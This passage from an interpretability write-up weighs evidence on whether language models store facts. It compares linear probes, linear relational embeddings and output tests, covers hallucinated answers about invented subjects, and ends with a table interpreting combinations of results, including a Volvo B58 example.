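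The word "mainly" also matters in their conclusion. On subject-driven errors, the best probe scored 0.69 for Llama, while the probability of the answer was no better than chance. Hidden states thus seem to contain some information about correctness that this probability does not. But the probe was trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, so its advantage raises the same doubts as the internal score in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

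Their result does not directly overturn *Inside-Out*, because a probe that only detects whether the model recognises a subject cannot rank different answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues give this as a reason to compare answers within each question. Their probe might still give high scores to any answer associated with the subject. For questions about spouses, a fair test would include parents, children and colleagues among the wrong answers. The Volvo example includes one such wrong answer, since "BMW engines" is associated with "B58", and the probe avoided it.

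### Linear relations and invented subjects

A readout can also agree with the model's output when there is no fact to read. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The correct response was to decline, but the models often gave plausible answers, such as that the nonexistent Tedoso Hall is in the United States.

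They wanted to know whether this happens more for relations that a linear readout can capture. For real facts, they fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict the object's vector $o$ from the subject's vector $s$. They then measured how much closer the prediction was to the object's direction than the subject's own vector had been:

$$\Delta\cos=\operatorname{mean}\big[\cos(Ws+b,\,o)-\cos(s,\,o)\big]$$

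The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average covers only real subjects that were not used to fit $W$ and $b$. A higher average means the relation is more linear by this measure, which closely tracks the faithfulness of an LRE.

The models invented answers about unfamiliar subjects more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For real subjects, when the models gave an answer, it was more likely to be correct if the relation was more linear, and wrong answers were also more likely to be plausible.

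One possible reason is that the model has learned a general way to get from a subject to an object, which produces an answer even for subjects it has no information about. Another is that linear relations often have few possible answers, such as countries, which are easy to guess. Lu and colleagues found that the correlation remained after they accounted for simple statistics of the answers, but they say they cannot fully separate the two explanations. They also stress that their correlational results do not establish the cause.

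An LRE gives an answer for any vector, including one for an invented building. If both the model and the LRE place Tedoso Hall in the United States, their agreement shows only that the LRE imitates the model well. Lu and colleagues did not apply their fitted maps to the invented subjects, so their results do not show how often this happens. Testing on invented subjects would be a useful control for any linear readout, because it would show how much agreement to expect without a stored fact.

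### What each pattern allows one to say

The table shows what one can conclude about a single fact from each combination of results. A readout "beats the controls" if it does better on new subjects than the same method with random weights, shuffled labels or common answers, and does not give the same answer for similar invented subjects. These controls usually apply to a whole relation, so even a good result is only probable evidence about one fact.

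| Output test | Internal readout | What one can say about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | Right, and beats the controls | The model has very probably stored the fact and can retrieve it. |
| Right under some wordings | Right, and beats the controls | The model has probably stored the fact, but retrieves it only under some wordings. |
| Right | Wrong | The model can produce the answer, by recall or by guessing. The readout may use the wrong layer or miss a nonlinear computation. |
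| Wrong under every wording | Right, and beats the controls | The hidden states favour the correct answer. The model has probably stored the fact if the readout also rejects wrong answers associated with the subject. |
| Wrong | Right, but does not beat the controls | The readout may have learned the answer from its training data, so it gives no good evidence that the model stored the fact. |
| Wrong | Gives the same wrong answer | The readout reproduces the model's error. The correct fact may be missing or stored elsewhere. |
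| Wrong | Gives another wrong answer | Neither test found the fact, but a different query or readout still might. |
| Wrong at first, right with a cue, context or reasoning | Not tested | The model can reach the answer with help. The more the help narrows the choice, the weaker the evidence of storage. |

The Volvo B58 comes closest to the fourth row, because Gemma's most probable answer was BMW while the probe put both correct answers first. The probe also rejected "BMW engines", which is evidence against a simple association with "B58". Gemma's hidden states therefore favoured the right company. But Gemma was tested on only one wording of the question, and the bus's name contains "Volvo", so we can't tell whether Gemma had learned who makes the bus or the probe relied on the hint in the name.
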